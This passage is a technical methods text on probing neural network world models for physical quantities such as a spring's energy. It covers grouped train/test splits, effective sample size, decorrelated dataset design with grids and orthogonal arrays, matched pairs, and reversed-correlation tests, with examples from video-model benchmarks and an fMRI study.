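If the probe beats the baseline, the activations contain information that the listed proxies lack, which may be energy or an unlisted proxy. If the two scores are equal, the probe's score isn't evidence that the network represents energy. Equal scores don't prove that the probe reads the proxies either, because two predictors can make different errors and reach the same R². Testing whether it does requires a conditional probe, which measures what the activations add to the baseline.

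### Frames are not independent samples

Both scores also depend on how the researcher divides the data. Total energy is constant along a frictionless trajectory, so Bao's 52 analysis trajectories of 120 frames each contain 6,240 rows but only about 52 different energies.

Suppose a researcher has 200 video clips of 100 frames each, with an energy label on every frame, and trains a probe on a random 80% of the frames. Nearly every clip will have frames in both the training and test sets. If each clip leaves a constant mark on the activations, for example through the shade of its background, a linear probe on 512 activations has enough weights to map each of the 200 marks to its clip's energy. The test frames carry the same marks, so the probe can score close to 1 without any information about the motion.

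A grouped split prevents this by keeping all frames of a trajectory together in either the training set or the test set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider split their 1,000 episodes this way, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. *PhyLatent* (2026), another study of world models, splits its data 70/30 by episode and repeats this with three random splits. A control task can show how much a frame-level split inflates a score. The researcher assigns each trajectory a random energy, the same in all its frames, and trains the probe to predict it. Any score clearly above 0 comes from recognising trajectories and should disappear under a grouped split. However, grouping does not remove confounding, because amplitude predicts energy just as well in a new trajectory.

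Sometimes a train/test split has to keep together a group larger than one trajectory. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, examined a benchmark of simulated drone flights in which a classifier has to name the intent of each flight, such as reconnaissance or strike. Its 176 sequences come from only 22 flight programs, each rendered with eight combinations of aircraft and payload. A classifier that used only the position and size of the box around the drone reached 94.3% accuracy, both when the researchers held out single sequences and when they held out one aircraft-and-payload combination at a time. When they held out whole programs, accuracy fell to 40.8%, against 27.3% for always guessing the most common intent. The same box measurements identified the flight program 93.7% of the time, so the classifier could have worked largely by matching each program to its intent.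 For springs, the equivalent is to keep together all runs that share the same stiffness, mass and amplitude and differ only in starting phase or camera angle.

Repeated measurement also makes a dataset look larger than it is. For n rows in groups of m, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the intraclass correlation, the share of a quantity's variance that lies between groups. A conserved energy has ρ = 1, so n_eff is just the number of trajectories. In the drone data, ρ is 0.680 for radial velocity, the rate at which the distance to the drone changes, and 0.826 for relative acceleration. With n = 176 and m = 8, the formula gives 30.6 and 26.0 independent sequences, the figures that Su and Zhang report. The correction applies in full to a readout that is also constant within each group, as amplitude is within a frictionless trajectory. It is too severe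 for one that varies within groups.

Permutation controls have to respect the same groups, which means shuffling energies between whole trajectories instead of single frames. In the drone study, one measure of image motion correlated with radial velocity at 0.257. If the 176 sequences were independent, a correlation that large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.0006, well below the study's threshold of 0.0045, which allows for the eleven measures of this type that the researchers tried. Shuffling by program instead gave a probability of 0.030, which is above the threshold.

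The small effective sample also limits what a low score can show. Su and Zhang calculate that a correlation must reach 0.443 for their test to detect it 80% of the time, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. With 176 independent sequences, about 0.21 would have been enough. They checked the calculation by adding artificial signals of known strength to the data the readout used. The test detected a correlation of 0.45 in 95% of trials, but one of 0.30 in only 29%.

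## Designing trajectory datasets that separate the quantities

A probe that reads amplitude and one that reads energy make different predictions only on trajectories where the two quantities don't vary together. Grouped splits and shuffled labels don't create such trajectories, so the researcher has to simulate them in a decorrelated dataset, where the target varies independently of named proxies.

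Psychologists have used this approach to find out which cues people rely on. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty*, a philosophical paper on perception, describes how Jacobs, Runeson and Michaels (2001) showed people computer simulations of two colliding balls and asked how the balls' masses compared. The changes in the balls' velocities determine the mass ratio exactly. The difference between the balls' speeds after impact and the difference between their scattering angles are simpler cues that may correlate with the ratio. The researchers controlled how well each simple cue predicted the ratio by choosing which collisions to show. Participants judged 64 collisions, practised on two blocks of 74 in which they were told the correct answer, and then judged another 64 without feedback.

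In one experiment, all three cues correlated highly with the mass ratio, and participants kept using whichever cue they had started with. In another, only the velocity changes correlated highly, and participants switched to them. Participants in the first experiment had no reason to abandon a simple cue that worked. Training a network on a single spring creates the same situation, although people and networks may differ in how readily they switch.

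### The procedure

Researchers usually sample the simulator's parameters and accept whatever energies result. To decorrelate a dataset, they can instead sample the target and its proxies, then calculate which parameters produce them.

1. List the target, every proxy that the network could plausibly encode, and the simulator's parameters.
2. Write down the identities that link them. For a frictionless spring, these are E = ½kA², E = ½mv² and v = A√(k/m), where v is again the maximum speed. Any two of them imply the third.
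3. Choose which quantities to sample independently. Their number cannot exceed the number of free parameters, and none of them may follow from the others. Apart from its starting phase, the spring has three free parameters: stiffness, mass and amplitude. Energy, amplitude and maximum speed are therefore a valid choice. Amplitude, maximum speed and frequency are not, because any two of them determine the third.
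4. Draw values for the chosen quantities and solve the identities for the parameters.
5. Discard infeasible cases, such as oscillations too fast for the time step or swings that leave the camera's view.
6. Calculate the correlations among all the listed quantities on the trajectories that remain.
7. Check that the network's input still reveals the target.

If either of the last two checks fails, the researcher has to return to the third step and choose different quantities or ranges.

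### Twenty-seven springs

The dataset can contain simulations of all 27 combinations of energy E (1, 2 and 4 joules), amplitude A (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 metres) and maximum speed v (1, 2 and 4 metres per second). Each combination determines the stiffness, k = 2E/A², and the mass, m = 2E/v². For example, an energy of 2 joules with an amplitude of 0.2 metres and a maximum speed of 2 metres per second requires a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and a mass of 1 kilogram.

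| Quantity | How it is set | Smallest | Largest | Correlation of its logarithm with log E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Sampled | 0.1 m | 0.4 m | 0 |
| Maximum speed | Sampled | 1 m/s | 4 m/s | 0 |
| Frequency | v/A | 2.5 rad/s | 40 rad/s | 0 |
| Stiffness | 2E/A² | 12.5 N/m | 800 N/m | 0.45 |
| Mass | 2E/v² | 0.125 kg | 8 kg | 0.45 |

The fourfold ranges of the sampled quantities produce a 16-fold range of frequencies and 64-fold ranges of stiffness and mass. The frequencies matter most for the simulation. The fastest spring completes a swing in 0.157 seconds and the slowest in 2.5 seconds. Recording the fastest at 20 points per swing requires a time step of about 0.008 seconds, and two swings of the slowest then take 640 steps. Liao and Cao use a step size of 0.02. If that is in seconds, it would give the fastest spring fewer than eight points per swing, and video at 30 frames per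 second would give it fewer than five.

A time step proportional to each spring's period would shorten the recordings, but it would also give every recording the same number of points per oscillation. A network that received only the positions could not then distinguish a fast spring from a slow one.

### Where the correlation goes

Energy no longer correlates with amplitude or maximum speed, but it does correlate with stiffness and mass. No choice of values can remove all of these correlations. Taking the covariance of log E with both sides of log E = log ½ + log k + 2 log A gives

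Var(log E) = Cov(log E, log k) + 2 Cov(log E, log A).

If energy varies, the left side is positive, so at least one of the covariances must be nonzero. The same holds for mass and maximum speed. Quantities linked by an identity cannot all be independent, so removing the correlation with one quantity leaves a correlation with another.

When log energy and log amplitude have zero covariance, the correlation between log energy and log stiffness equals the ratio of their standard deviations, σ_E/σ_k. This correlation shrinks as the range of stiffness grows, but widening that range requires a wider range of amplitudes. With the same three energies, reducing the correlation from 0.45 to 0.1 would take an almost thousandfold range of amplitudes.

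It is better to move the correlation to quantities that the network cannot infer from its input. Positions reveal amplitude, frequency and speed, but not stiffness or mass separately. The 27 springs therefore seem well designed for a network that receives only positions, but the lack of separate information about stiffness and mass also makes the task impossible for that network.

### When positions no longer reveal energy

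Three of the springs have an amplitude of 0.2 metres and a maximum speed of 2 metres per second. Their masses are 0.5, 1 and 2 kilograms and their stiffnesses are 50, 100 and 200 newtons per metre, so all three oscillate at 10 radians per second. If they start at the same point in the cycle, their positions are the same at every time step. The 27 springs therefore produce only nine different motions, each with three energy labels.

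A network given only positions computes the same activations for all three labels, so a probe's score here is not evidence about what the network has learned. No probe can do better than predicting the average energy, so R² can be at most 0. It can be much lower if the researcher holds out one spring at a time. A probe flexible enough to memorise the other two springs with the same motion will then predict their average energy for the held-out spring, which gives an R² of −1.25.

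One remedy is to switch the target to energy per unit mass, ½v², which positions do determine. Its values are 0.5, 2 and 8 joules per kilogram, each at all three amplitudes, so a readout of amplitude alone scores 0. However, it is still a fixed function of maximum speed, and its logarithm correlates with log frequency at 0.71.

The other remedy is to reveal the mass, either as an extra input or through an event such as a push of known force. The network can then use mass as a proxy for energy, because log mass correlates with log energy at 0.45. To remove this correlation, the researcher can build a second dataset in which energy, mass and amplitude vary independently, with the same relative spacing of values as before, and maximum speed is calculated from them. In that dataset, energy doesn't correlate with mass, but log energy correlates with log maximum speed at 0.71.

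Testing the same fitted probe on both datasets is more informative than testing it on only one. A readout of speed alone fails on the first, a readout of mass alone fails on the second, and a readout of amplitude alone fails on both. Stiffness correlates with energy at 0.45 in both datasets, so ruling it out requires a third, such as one that samples energy, stiffness and maximum speed. A readout that combines mass and speed correctly everywhere is a readout of energy, but the probe may have combined them itself. If the activations store log mass and log speed separately, the probe can produce log energy with a weighted sum.

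### Grids, random draws and orthogonal arrays

The 27 springs form a full grid, which includes every combination of the sampled values, so each sampled quantity is independent of all the others taken together. Each additional quantity with three values triples the number of trajectories, to 81 with a fourth quantity and 243 with a fifth.

Published video datasets use small parameter grids. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for video models, selects one physical parameter for each type of event, such as the mass of the moving object in collisions, and renders all variations with low, medium and high values. *PhysLoop* (2026) varies two to four parameters in each of 2,500 simulated events and includes all valid combinations. It has 100,000 videos, or only about 40 per event, filmed from three to five viewpoints. Extra viewpoints help separate physics from appearance but add no new combinations of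 physical parameters.

Restricting a grid to valid combinations can bring a correlation back. If the simulator cannot handle masses above 4 kilograms, the grid loses the three springs with an energy of 4 joules and a maximum speed of 1 metre per second, and the logarithms of energy and speed then correlate at 0.23. Removing all nine springs with that speed returns the correlation to zero but discards a third of the dataset. A frequency limit leaves energy and speed uncorrelated, because frequency is v/A and the limit removes all three energies for each combination of speed and amplitude it excludes.

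Drawing the values at random avoids the fixed levels of a grid and works for any number of trajectories. Even when the quantities are drawn independently, a finite sample has chance correlations between them, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of trajectories. This is 0.20 for 27 trajectories and 0.03 for 1,000. Random sampling is probably good enough when the dataset is large and the simulation takes little compute.

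Latin hypercube sampling spreads the values of each quantity more evenly than independent draws do. It divides each quantity's range into as many equal intervals as there are trajectories and places one value in each interval (Lin and Tang, 2014, *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*). But it doesn't control how the quantities combine. In Lin and Tang's example with five runs and three quantities, the first two correlate at −0.7 because the points fall roughly along a diagonal. Chance correlations in a randomly generated Latin hypercube of n trajectories have the same standard deviation as in independent draws, 1/√(n − 1).

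Orthogonal Latin hypercubes remove these correlations. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025), a review of sampling designs for computer simulations, recommends them for estimating linear effects separately, but notes that they may still leave parts of the parameter space empty. They also don't exist for every sample size. *A new and flexible method for constructing designs for computer experiments* (2010) proves that none with two or more columns has 4k + 2 runs, where k is any whole number, which excludes sizes such as 26 and 30. Nearly orthogonal versions are easier to find and may allow correlations up to a small limit, such as 0.05.

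Orthogonal arrays reduce the cost of a grid by including only some of its combinations. Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, define the strength of an array as the number t for which any t columns contain every combination of their levels equally often. An array of strength two with nine rows can hold up to four quantities with three levels each, where a full grid needs 81 rows. Using three of its columns for the spring gives the following nine energies:

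| | Maximum speed 1 m/s | Maximum speed 2 m/s | Maximum speed 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amplitude 0.1 m** | 1 J | 2 J | 4 J |
| **Amplitude 0.2 m** | 2 J | 4 J | 1 J |
| **Amplitude 0.4 m** | 4 J | 1 J | 2 J |

Each energy occurs once at every amplitude and once at every speed, so neither quantity predicts energy by itself, but the two together determine it completely. The nine springs have nine different motions, each with one energy. Unless a grouped split keeps all recordings of each spring together, a flexible probe can memorise which motion goes with which energy and score close to 1 on a network that has no information about mass.

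Statisticians call the underlying problem aliasing, which means that the effect of one factor cannot be distinguished from a combined effect of others. Aliasing can also be partial. Lin and Stufken give a 12-run array for eleven two-level factors in which every pair of columns is balanced, but the third column has an absolute correlation of 1/3 with the interaction of the first two. A flexible model that predicts the third column from the first two would reach an R² of 1/9.

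The array needs a strength of three to keep energy independent of any two proxies taken together. For three quantities with three levels, that is the full grid of 27 again, but the array can include a fourth quantity without adding trajectories. More generally, the strength should be at least one more than the number of proxies that the probe might combine.

Researchers can also combine arrays with Latin hypercubes. *Orthogonal Arrays for Computer Experiments, Integration and Visualization* (Owen, 1992) uses arrays to extend the even coverage of Latin hypercubes from single variables to several at once. Lin and Tang describe a related construction, in which the researcher divides each level of the array into smaller intervals and randomly assigns that level's rows to them. Applied to the 27 springs on a log scale, this puts one spring in each cell of the original grid, but no two springs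 share an energy, amplitude or speed. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.09, less than half that of random draws, and the researcher can generate many designs and keep the best.

For four quantities with three levels each, the options compare as follows.

| Scheme | Trajectories | What is independent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 81 | Each quantity and all the others together | Cost triples with each added quantity |
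| Random draws | Any number | Everything, apart from chance correlations | Chance correlations in small datasets |
| Random Latin hypercube | Any number | Everything, apart from chance correlations | The same, despite even coverage of each quantity |
| Orthogonal array, strength two | 9 | Any two quantities | Two quantities can determine a third |
| Orthogonal array, strength three | 27 | Any three quantities | Three quantities can determine the fourth |

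### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two trajectories that agree on one quantity and differ on another. For example, two mass-spring systems, each with a mass of 1 kilogram and an energy of 2 joules, can have amplitudes of 0.1 and 0.4 metres if their stiffnesses are 400 and 25 newtons per metre. A probe that reads energy should give the same value for both. If it reads squared amplitude instead, its prediction will be 16 times as large for the second system.

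The reverse pair has equal amplitude and different energy. With a mass of 1 kilogram and an amplitude of 0.2 metres, stiffnesses of 50 and 200 newtons per metre give energies of 1 and 4 joules. A readout of amplitude would be the same for both. But the mass on the stiffer spring also moves twice as fast, so this pair cannot rule out a readout of speed. If the speeds matched too, the two motions would be identical and only mass and stiffness could differ. Each pair tests energy against only some proxies, so a researcher needs several types of pair to cover the list.

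*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 319 pairs of prompts to test whether video generators respond correctly to a physical change. Both prompts in a pair accompany the same real image, which comes from a driving or robot-arm dataset and shows the scene just before the action starts. The prompts differ in one variable: surface friction, material or medium, obstacle layout, where an action is applied, how strong it is, or when its parts occur. The researchers kept only variables they could change with everything else fixed. Neither prompt mentions the outcome, so the generator cannot copy it from the text.

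None of the nine generators scored above 52% on the paired measure, and the four open-source ones scored around 28%. Many produced two videos that looked plausible individually but did not differ in the right way. Scores were lowest for friction, at 14.2%, and reached 40.4% for the strength of an action, which changes the video more visibly. Li and colleagues found a similar gap using pairs of simulated scenes on either side of a critical value, such as the speed at which a sliding book tips a can onto a shelf. The generator most accurate on single scenes near such values scored 67.0% and 69.6% with two prompt formats, but it got both scenes in a pair right in only 23.1% and 18.7% of the cases that could be judged.

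These benchmarks test generated videos, but the same design works for a probe's predictions. One limitation is that changing one cause also changes its effects. When Li and colleagues change a rolling object's linear speed, for example, its angular speed changes too. A pair that differs in friction also differs in how quickly things slow down, so it cannot show whether a probe detects friction or deceleration. Separating the two requires changing a second cause as well, such as gravity, to cancel friction's effect on the motion.

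Some pairs should produce no difference in motion. In *Principia* (2026), another benchmark for video models, two blocks of different mass slide down opposite faces of a tent-shaped ramp, and both faces have the same angle and surface. The blocks should reach the bottom together because mass cancels from their acceleration. If a probe distinguishes the masses in such a video, it must be using the blocks' appearance or something other than their motion.

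Pairs of naturally occurring videos are harder to interpret. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, compared categories of human action that differ in grasp angle, object shape or the timing of movements. A video network's internal states differed significantly between the categories in all three comparisons. Liu chose categories that limited other visual differences but could not hold them fixed, and left direct manipulation of single variables to later work. The results therefore only suggest that the network is sensitive to the physical variables.

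Each comparison requires two simulations. Pairs measure changes around particular settings, so they cannot replace a broad dataset for fitting the probe. If a researcher does fit a probe on pairs, a grouped split should keep both members of each pair together, as *PhysLoop* does with all variants of an event.

### Separating energy from elapsed time

Friction only removes energy, so log energy falls with time in every damped trajectory. Varying the starting energy, damping rate, clip length and start time can weaken this correlation, but each change has side effects.

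In the earlier case with γT = 1 and a fourfold range of starting energies, log energy and time correlate at −0.82. Letting γT vary evenly between 0 and 2 weakens this correlation to −0.60, but log energy then also correlates with the damping rate at −0.60. Varying the damping cannot remove the correlation with time as long as the average damping rate stays positive, because log energy still falls on average during a clip.

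Shorter clips help because friction has less time to act. Halving the clip length, so that γT = 0.5, brings the correlation to −0.59. The clips must still be long enough to reveal the frequency, which takes several seconds for the slowest of the 27 springs. If clip lengths vary, the researcher should draw them independently of the physical quantities. Ending each clip when the motion becomes too small to see would make its length a proxy for starting energy, since springs with more energy take longer to come to rest.

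Starting each clip after a random delay from the mass's release separates frame number from time since release. A network may have access to the frame number, which counts from the start of the clip, but not to the time since release. If the delay is between 0 and T, again with γT = 1, the correlation of log energy with frame number weakens from −0.82 to −0.63, but its correlation with time since release strengthens to −0.90. The delay is therefore useful only if the network cannot compute the time since release from its input.

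The general procedure can remove the correlation entirely if the researcher uses one frame from each trajectory. The researcher samples the energy at that frame, the elapsed time and the damping rate independently, then calculates the starting energy as E(0) = E(t)e^(2γt). For an energy of 4 joules at γt = 1, the spring must start with about 30 joules. Starting energy is now correlated with elapsed time, because trajectories probed later start with more energy. This design uses simulations inefficiently, and the network may still encode the initial amplitude, which therefore belongs on the list of proxies.

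### Checking the finished dataset

Most checks need only the parameters and formulas, so the researcher can run them on a million draws before simulating anything. The final training and test sets each need checking again, because discarded cases and small samples introduce correlations that the original design did not have.

The first step is to calculate the linear and rank correlations between the target and each proxy. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it is 1 for any relationship that always increases, however curved. Both correlations can be low even when the dependence is strong. In the nine-spring array, both are zero between energy and amplitude and between energy and speed, although amplitude and speed together determine energy.

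Liao and Cao showed the same problem inside a network. They made the network pass its information through a layer with only two activations, which stored the state of the system. Energy is a function of that state, but a linear probe recovered it with an R² of only about 0.003. A linear proxy baseline can fail in the same way, so the researcher also needs a flexible one.

In the 27-spring grid, a linear prediction of log energy from log mass has an R² of 0.20, but the best possible prediction from mass has an R² of 0.33. The two differ because, with the chosen levels, masses of 0.25, 1 and 4 kilograms happen to occur only at an energy of 2 joules. Drawing energy and speed continuously over the same ranges removes this coincidence and lowers the maximum R² to 0.25. When log energy is predicted from mass and stiffness together, the grid gives an R² of 0.33 with a linear prediction and 0.56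 with a flexible one.

A flexible enough baseline that receives both mass and maximum speed will score 1 even on a well-designed dataset, because those two quantities define energy. The researcher should therefore run the baseline on each proxy alone and on every combination that does not determine energy algebraically. For the 27 springs, amplitude, speed and frequency together should score no better than 0.

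A test of whether the target can be recovered from the input must use the data the network will receive. A simple method is to search for pairs with nearly identical inputs but different targets, which would have immediately exposed the problem with the 27 springs. The input format also matters. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that no encoder can recover instantaneous velocity from a single frame, because the frame shows only positions at that moment. A probe for kinetic energy on single frames would therefore have to rely on correlated features of the scene.

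Li and colleagues use a more thorough method for their videos. They replay each scene in a simulator with different values of one parameter, such as gravity, and measure how closely each replay matches the video. A clear best match gives an estimate of the parameter, but if all values match about equally well, the video does not reveal it. They warn that even a sharp best match does not show that several parameters can be recovered together, because the search holds the others fixed. The spring illustrates this limitation. Varying its mass at fixed stiffness changes the frequency and gives a clear best match, but varying both in proportion leaves every replay identical.

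## Testing probes on parameter values and combinations they have not seen

Researchers often have to fit a probe on data in which energy and amplitude vary together, because they cannot rerun the simulator or because the dataset that separates the two quantities is small. They can still choose which trajectories to keep for testing, and that choice determines whether a held-out parameter sweep can reveal that the probe reads amplitude instead of energy.

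Nine springs are enough to compare the options. Each carries a 1-kilogram mass, so we can calculate its energy E from its positions, and then its stiffness from k = 2E/A², where A is the amplitude.

| | Energy 1 J | Energy 2 J | Energy 4 J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amplitude 0.1 m** | 200 N/m | 400 N/m | 800 N/m |
| **Amplitude 0.2 m** | 50 N/m | 100 N/m | 200 N/m |
| **Amplitude 0.4 m** | 12.5 N/m | 25 N/m | 50 N/m |

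### Four ways to hold out data

The mildest test holds out values inside the range, for example by fitting the probe on energies near 1 and 4 joules and testing it near 2. *OneWorld* (2026), a study of networks that predict the effects of actions, holds out the values a quarter and three quarters of the way along each physical factor's range, and draws both factors of each test world from these values. This kind of test catches a probe that has memorised the sampled values or behaves erratically between them. It doesn't catch a probe that reads amplitude instead of energy if the two have the same relationship across the whole range. The test also requires quantities that have an order. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, holds out in-between values of position, size and rotation, but tests shape and colour on all their classes.

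Testing on values beyond the training range is harder, and it mainly detects readouts that only approximate the target. On a single spring, the linear readout of amplitude scores 0.94 for amplitudes from 0 to 1 metre but −0.77 for amplitudes from 1 to 2 metres, where its straight line falls increasingly below the true energy. A readout of squared amplitude would still score 1, so the linear readout fails because it fits the wrong curve, not because amplitude is the wrong quantity. A failure is easier to trace when only one parameter at a time goes beyond its training range. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) raises the damping of one joint of a simulated arm past its training range and keeps the other joint's damping fixed.

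Kutluozen and colleagues ran such tests on drawings of faces, fitting probes on part of one property's range and testing them outside it. For the radius of the face, the probe scored 0.96 on a trained image network and 0.20 on an untrained copy. For skin hue, both scores were negative. Probes can sometimes pass on untrained networks too. In the same group's two-number simulation, probes fitted near the centre of the range and tested near its edges reached 0.89 on a random network about 1,000 units wide.

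In a test on held-out combinations, the probe has seen every value in training but not every pairing. One way to hold out pairings is a checkerboard split, in which the probe trains on alternate cells of the grid and is tested on the rest. Kutluozen and colleagues found that linear probes on one pretrained network scored almost the same on a checkerboard split (0.42, 0.95 and 0.85 on three standard image datasets) as on an ordinary split (0.42, 0.96 and 0.85). A checkerboard split detects a flexible probe that has learned particular pairings, but it leaves the two quantities uncorrelated in both halves.

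Holding out opposite corners of the grid creates a correlation in the remaining data. Suppose the researcher removes the spring with the smallest amplitude and highest energy and the one with the largest amplitude and lowest energy. Across the remaining seven springs, log energy and log amplitude correlate at 0.5. A readout of amplitude scores 0.25 on those seven and −1.25 on the two held-out springs.

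In the reversed-correlation test, energy rises with amplitude in the fitting data and falls with it in the test data, so a readout of energy and a readout of amplitude make opposite predictions.

### The reversed test on a spring

A researcher can fit the probe on the three springs along the diagonal of the table, with amplitudes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 metres and energies of 1, 2 and 4 joules, and then test it on the other two corners, where an amplitude of 0.1 metres goes with 4 joules and one of 0.4 metres with 1 joule. For energy to fall as amplitude rises, stiffness must fall faster than 1/A². Between these two springs, it drops from 800 to 12.5 newtons per metre.

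A probe that reads energy correctly predicts 4 joules and 1 joule, so its R² is 1. A probe that reads amplitude has fitted a rule of 10 joules per metre, so it predicts 1 joule and 4 joules instead. On a log₂ scale, each prediction is off by 2, for a total squared error of 8. Predicting the mean log energy both times would give a total squared error of 2, so the amplitude probe's R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

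Testing on an ordinary held-out range would not have revealed this. If the researcher had continued the diagonal to amplitudes of 0.8 and 1.6 metres, with energies of 8 and 16 joules, the same ratio of 10 joules per metre would have predicted both energies exactly.

Real datasets have looser correlations. Suppose log energy and log amplitude keep the same averages and spreads in both sets, but correlate at r_fit in the fitting data and r_test in the test data. In units of standard deviations, the amplitude readout predicts r_fit times the amplitude. Its squared error averages 1 − 2 r_fit r_test + r_fit², so

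R² = 2 r_fit r_test − r_fit².

When the test correlation is equal and opposite to the fitting correlation, this is −3 r_fit². The table lists the scores for a fitting correlation of 0.8. In its last row, the activations contain the exact amplitude and the energy with added noise. The variance of the noise is 36% of the variance of the energy. The best fit then has weights of 0.5 on the noisy energy and 0.4 on the amplitude.

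| What the activations hold | Test correlation 0.8 | Test correlation 0 | Test correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Amplitude only | 0.64 | −0.64 | −1.92 |
| Amplitude and noisy energy | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, and it is the easiest to misread. The network holds information about energy, but the probe uses amplitude to compensate for the noise, so it loses most of its score when the correlation reverses. A sharp drop therefore shows that the probe relied on amplitude, but the network may still hold information about energy.

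The reversal also applies only to the proxies it was designed for. All nine springs have the same mass, so a readout of maximum speed passes the test. Frequency's correlation with energy does reverse, from negative along the first diagonal to positive between the test springs, and a readout of frequency scores −15. The score is this low partly because the test springs oscillate at 3.5 and 28.3 radians per second, well outside the fitting springs' range of 7.1 to 14.1. Reversing one correlation on a spring easily pushes another quantity beyond its fitting range. Training the network on all nine springs and restricting only the probe's fitting data at least ensures that the network has been trained on the test motions.

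### Decoding mass from brain activity

Neuroscientists have used the same design on people. In *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019) used fMRI, which tracks blood flow, to record brain activity in six participants as they watched short videos of objects weighing 45 or 90 grams. The heavy and light versions looked identical. The objects splashed into water, fell onto a pillow or sat in the airflow of a hairdryer. The researchers trained a linear classifier on activity in brain regions that respond during physical reasoning. It learned to tell heavy from light in two of these scenarios and was tested on the third.

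The average accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Heavy objects caused more motion than light ones in the water and on the pillow, but they didn't move at all in front of the hairdryer. A classifier that had learned "more motion means heavier" from the first two scenarios should therefore have scored below 50% on the third. Accuracy was above 50% for every participant, whichever scenario the researchers left out.

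In six new participants, the classifier's accuracy was 63% when they judged mass and 61% when they judged the objects' colour. The 61% accuracy makes it less likely that the classifier was detecting a prepared answer of "light" or "heavy".

In another experiment, 20 participants watched objects slide down a ramp into a puck and predicted whether the puck would cross a line. The researchers chose four materials, a heavier and a lighter one at each of two levels of friction. They trained the classifier on the two slippery materials and tested it on the two rougher ones, and vice versa. Accuracy was 60%. Their measurements of motion in the videos show another, much smaller reversal, with slightly more motion for the heavier of the slippery materials and slightly less for the heavier of the rough ones. A heavier object launches the puck farther at either level of friction, so the classifier could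 also have separated heavy from light using activity related to the expected distance. The first two experiments had no puck, so this is a poor explanation for the results as a whole.

### Reading a failure

A probe may fail on new data for several reasons, each of which can be checked separately. The probe may have relied on a proxy, the network may be processing motion unlike anything it was trained on, or its activations may encode energy in the same pattern at a different scale.

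The researcher can fit a fresh probe in the new range, with the network still frozen and a grouped split, and treat its score as a ceiling. If the fresh probe does well where the old one failed, the activations still hold the information, but the old readout didn't transfer. If the fresh probe also fails, the activations probably no longer hold the target in a form that this type of probe can read. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) checks whether the type of probe explains such errors. Linear probes and two more flexible probes on a pretrained image network all made larger errors on physically intense cases than on moderate ones. The study concludes that the activations themselves poorly distinguish the relevant differences in the intense cases.

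The score of a fresh probe fitted on reversed data is a misleading ceiling. If the activations hold only amplitude, the fresh probe learns that energy falls with amplitude and scores 0.64, the same score the original probe got on its own data. The ceiling has to come from a fresh probe fitted on trajectories in the new range where energy and amplitude are uncorrelated. In the example above, this probe would score 0 if the activations held only amplitude and 0.74 if they also held a noisy version of energy.

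A researcher can check whether the network itself predicts poorly on unseen parameters by measuring its prediction error on the same trajectories used to test the probe. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Observer Effect in World Models* for networks that predict how simulated gas evolves. They fitted linear probes for total internal energy and tested them on 39 sets of simulations with parameters outside the training range. For the outer layers of a giant star, the best network had a prediction error of 0.02, and its probe's predictions correlated with the true energy at 0.91. For supernova explosions, all the networks had errors of 0.3 or more, and no probe's correlation exceeded about 0.2.

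Prediction error and probe error are less closely related than this comparison suggests. On the giant star, two other networks had prediction errors of 0.04 and 0.05, yet their probes' energy estimates were off by more than 90% on average. A network with a higher prediction error, 0.09, had a probe that was off by only 26%. A failed probe is unsurprising when the network's prediction error is high, but linear probes can also fail on networks that predict well.

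The network has to stay frozen during these checks, because retraining it can hide a failure. When Internò and colleagues retrained a whole network to predict supernova energy, the average error fell from 140% to 18%. Their successful results also need careful interpretation. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with energy for cooling rates outside the training range. But the network receives pressure as an input, and the internal energy of this gas is 1.5 times its pressure at every cooling rate, so a probe that reads pressure would pass any such test.

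To correct for a shifted scale, the researcher keeps the old probe's weights and refits only a gain that multiplies its output and an offset added to it. The researcher fits these on some trajectories from the new range and scores the result on the rest. Kutluozen and colleagues transferred position probes between two drawing styles with the same layout of people and animals. The uncorrected R² was −58.8. After rescaling, it was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.02 or less for untrained networks. Most of the error therefore came from the shifted scale, but the transferred probes still did much worse than probes fitted and tested within one style, which scored 0.91.

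A proxy can also score well after rescaling. The linear readout of amplitude that scored −0.77 between 1 and 2 metres reaches 0.99 with a new gain and offset. On reversed data, the amplitude readout reaches an R² of 0.64 only with a gain of −1. A change of scale alone would not invert the prediction, so researchers should always report the sign of the gain.

| Explanation | Fresh probe on uncorrelated data in the new range | Network's own prediction error there | New gain and offset on reversed data |
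|---|---|---|---|
| The probe read a proxy and the activations lack energy | About 0 | May be normal | Recovery only with a negative gain |
| The probe mixed a proxy with energy | Good | May be normal | Little recovery |
| The network is outside its training range | Usually poor | High | Little recovery |
| The scale has shifted | Good | Normal or high | Recovery with a positive gain |

Several explanations can hold together, and a network pushed far outside its training range may well change scale before it fails altogether.

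### Video generators tested on unfamiliar motion

Networks' outputs show most clearly how badly they can fail outside their training range. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional mechanics. In the simplest videos, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided elastically or a ball fell along a parabola. The generator received the first three frames, enough to determine the speed, and produced the rest. The researchers measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames.

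Training speeds ran from 1 to 4 units. For constant motion inside this range, the largest generator trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012, barely above the 0.010 that came from the measurement. On speeds and ball sizes outside the training range, its error was 0.427. Neither larger generators nor more data reliably reduced this out-of-range error.

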